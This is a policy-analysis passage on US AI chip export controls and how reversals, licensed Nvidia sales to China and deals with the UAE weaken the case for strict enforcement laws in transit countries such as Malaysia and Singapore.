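The United States dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* notes that large chip deals followed within days, and that crucial details of them were undisclosed or perhaps undecided. Eighteen months later, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed licence requirements on Singapore and Malaysia after all.

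Policy on Nvidia's H20 changed even faster. Washington lifted its restriction on the chip in July 2025, after only three months. During those months, smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China, according to *Financial Times* reporting cited by Epoch AI. Malaysia introduced its export permit that same July, and Malaysian officials who had defended the permit as necessary had reason to wonder how long the United States would keep restricting the chips it covered.

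#### Legal sales to China

Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to October 2026 were almost a hundred times the value of the servers Malaysia seized at its airport. That makes it harder to explain to Malaysian customs officers why a shipment of H200s without papers is serious.

Licensed sales come with conditions and exclude the most powerful chips. They may also help enforcement by taking customers away from smugglers. Epoch AI notes that demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall at first when the United States lifted its H20 restriction, although it is unclear what happened to that demand after China discouraged H20 purchases.

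The distinction between licensed and unlicensed chips is hard to defend abroad while Americans disagree about the goal of export controls. Representative John Moolenaar wants the best chips kept out of China. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) argues that American companies will no longer dominate the Chinese chip market, and that policymakers should not endanger those companies' lead elsewhere in a misguided attempt to hold China back. A transit country that passes a strict law to please one side may have to deal with a US government led by the other a few years later.

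#### Rewards for other reasons

US treatment of the UAE has made it less clear that access to American AI technology depends on a country's conduct. When the Biden administration let Microsoft sell advanced AI technology to the UAE in 2024, it required G42 to cut ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers, according to CEPA. In July 2026 the UAE got much better access, apparently in return for its investments and its help against Iran.

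Washington is entitled to reward an ally for military help, but it rewarded the UAE with chip access, which it also uses to encourage enforcement. Just Security expects Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to ask for similar terms. If they get them for similar reasons, Singapore will have little cause to think that another fraud trial would improve its own position. Just Security also warns that a change of leadership in Washington could undo the UAE's gains.

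Governments that distrust American promises have good reason to prefer measures they can easily reverse, such as Singapore's advisories and the permit Malaysia created through a ministry directive. The data centre law that Malaysia is considering would be harder to undo, and Chinese customers might dislike its requirement that they identify themselves. BIS could strengthen the case for the law by saying in advance whether passing and enforcing it would get Malaysia off the November list.
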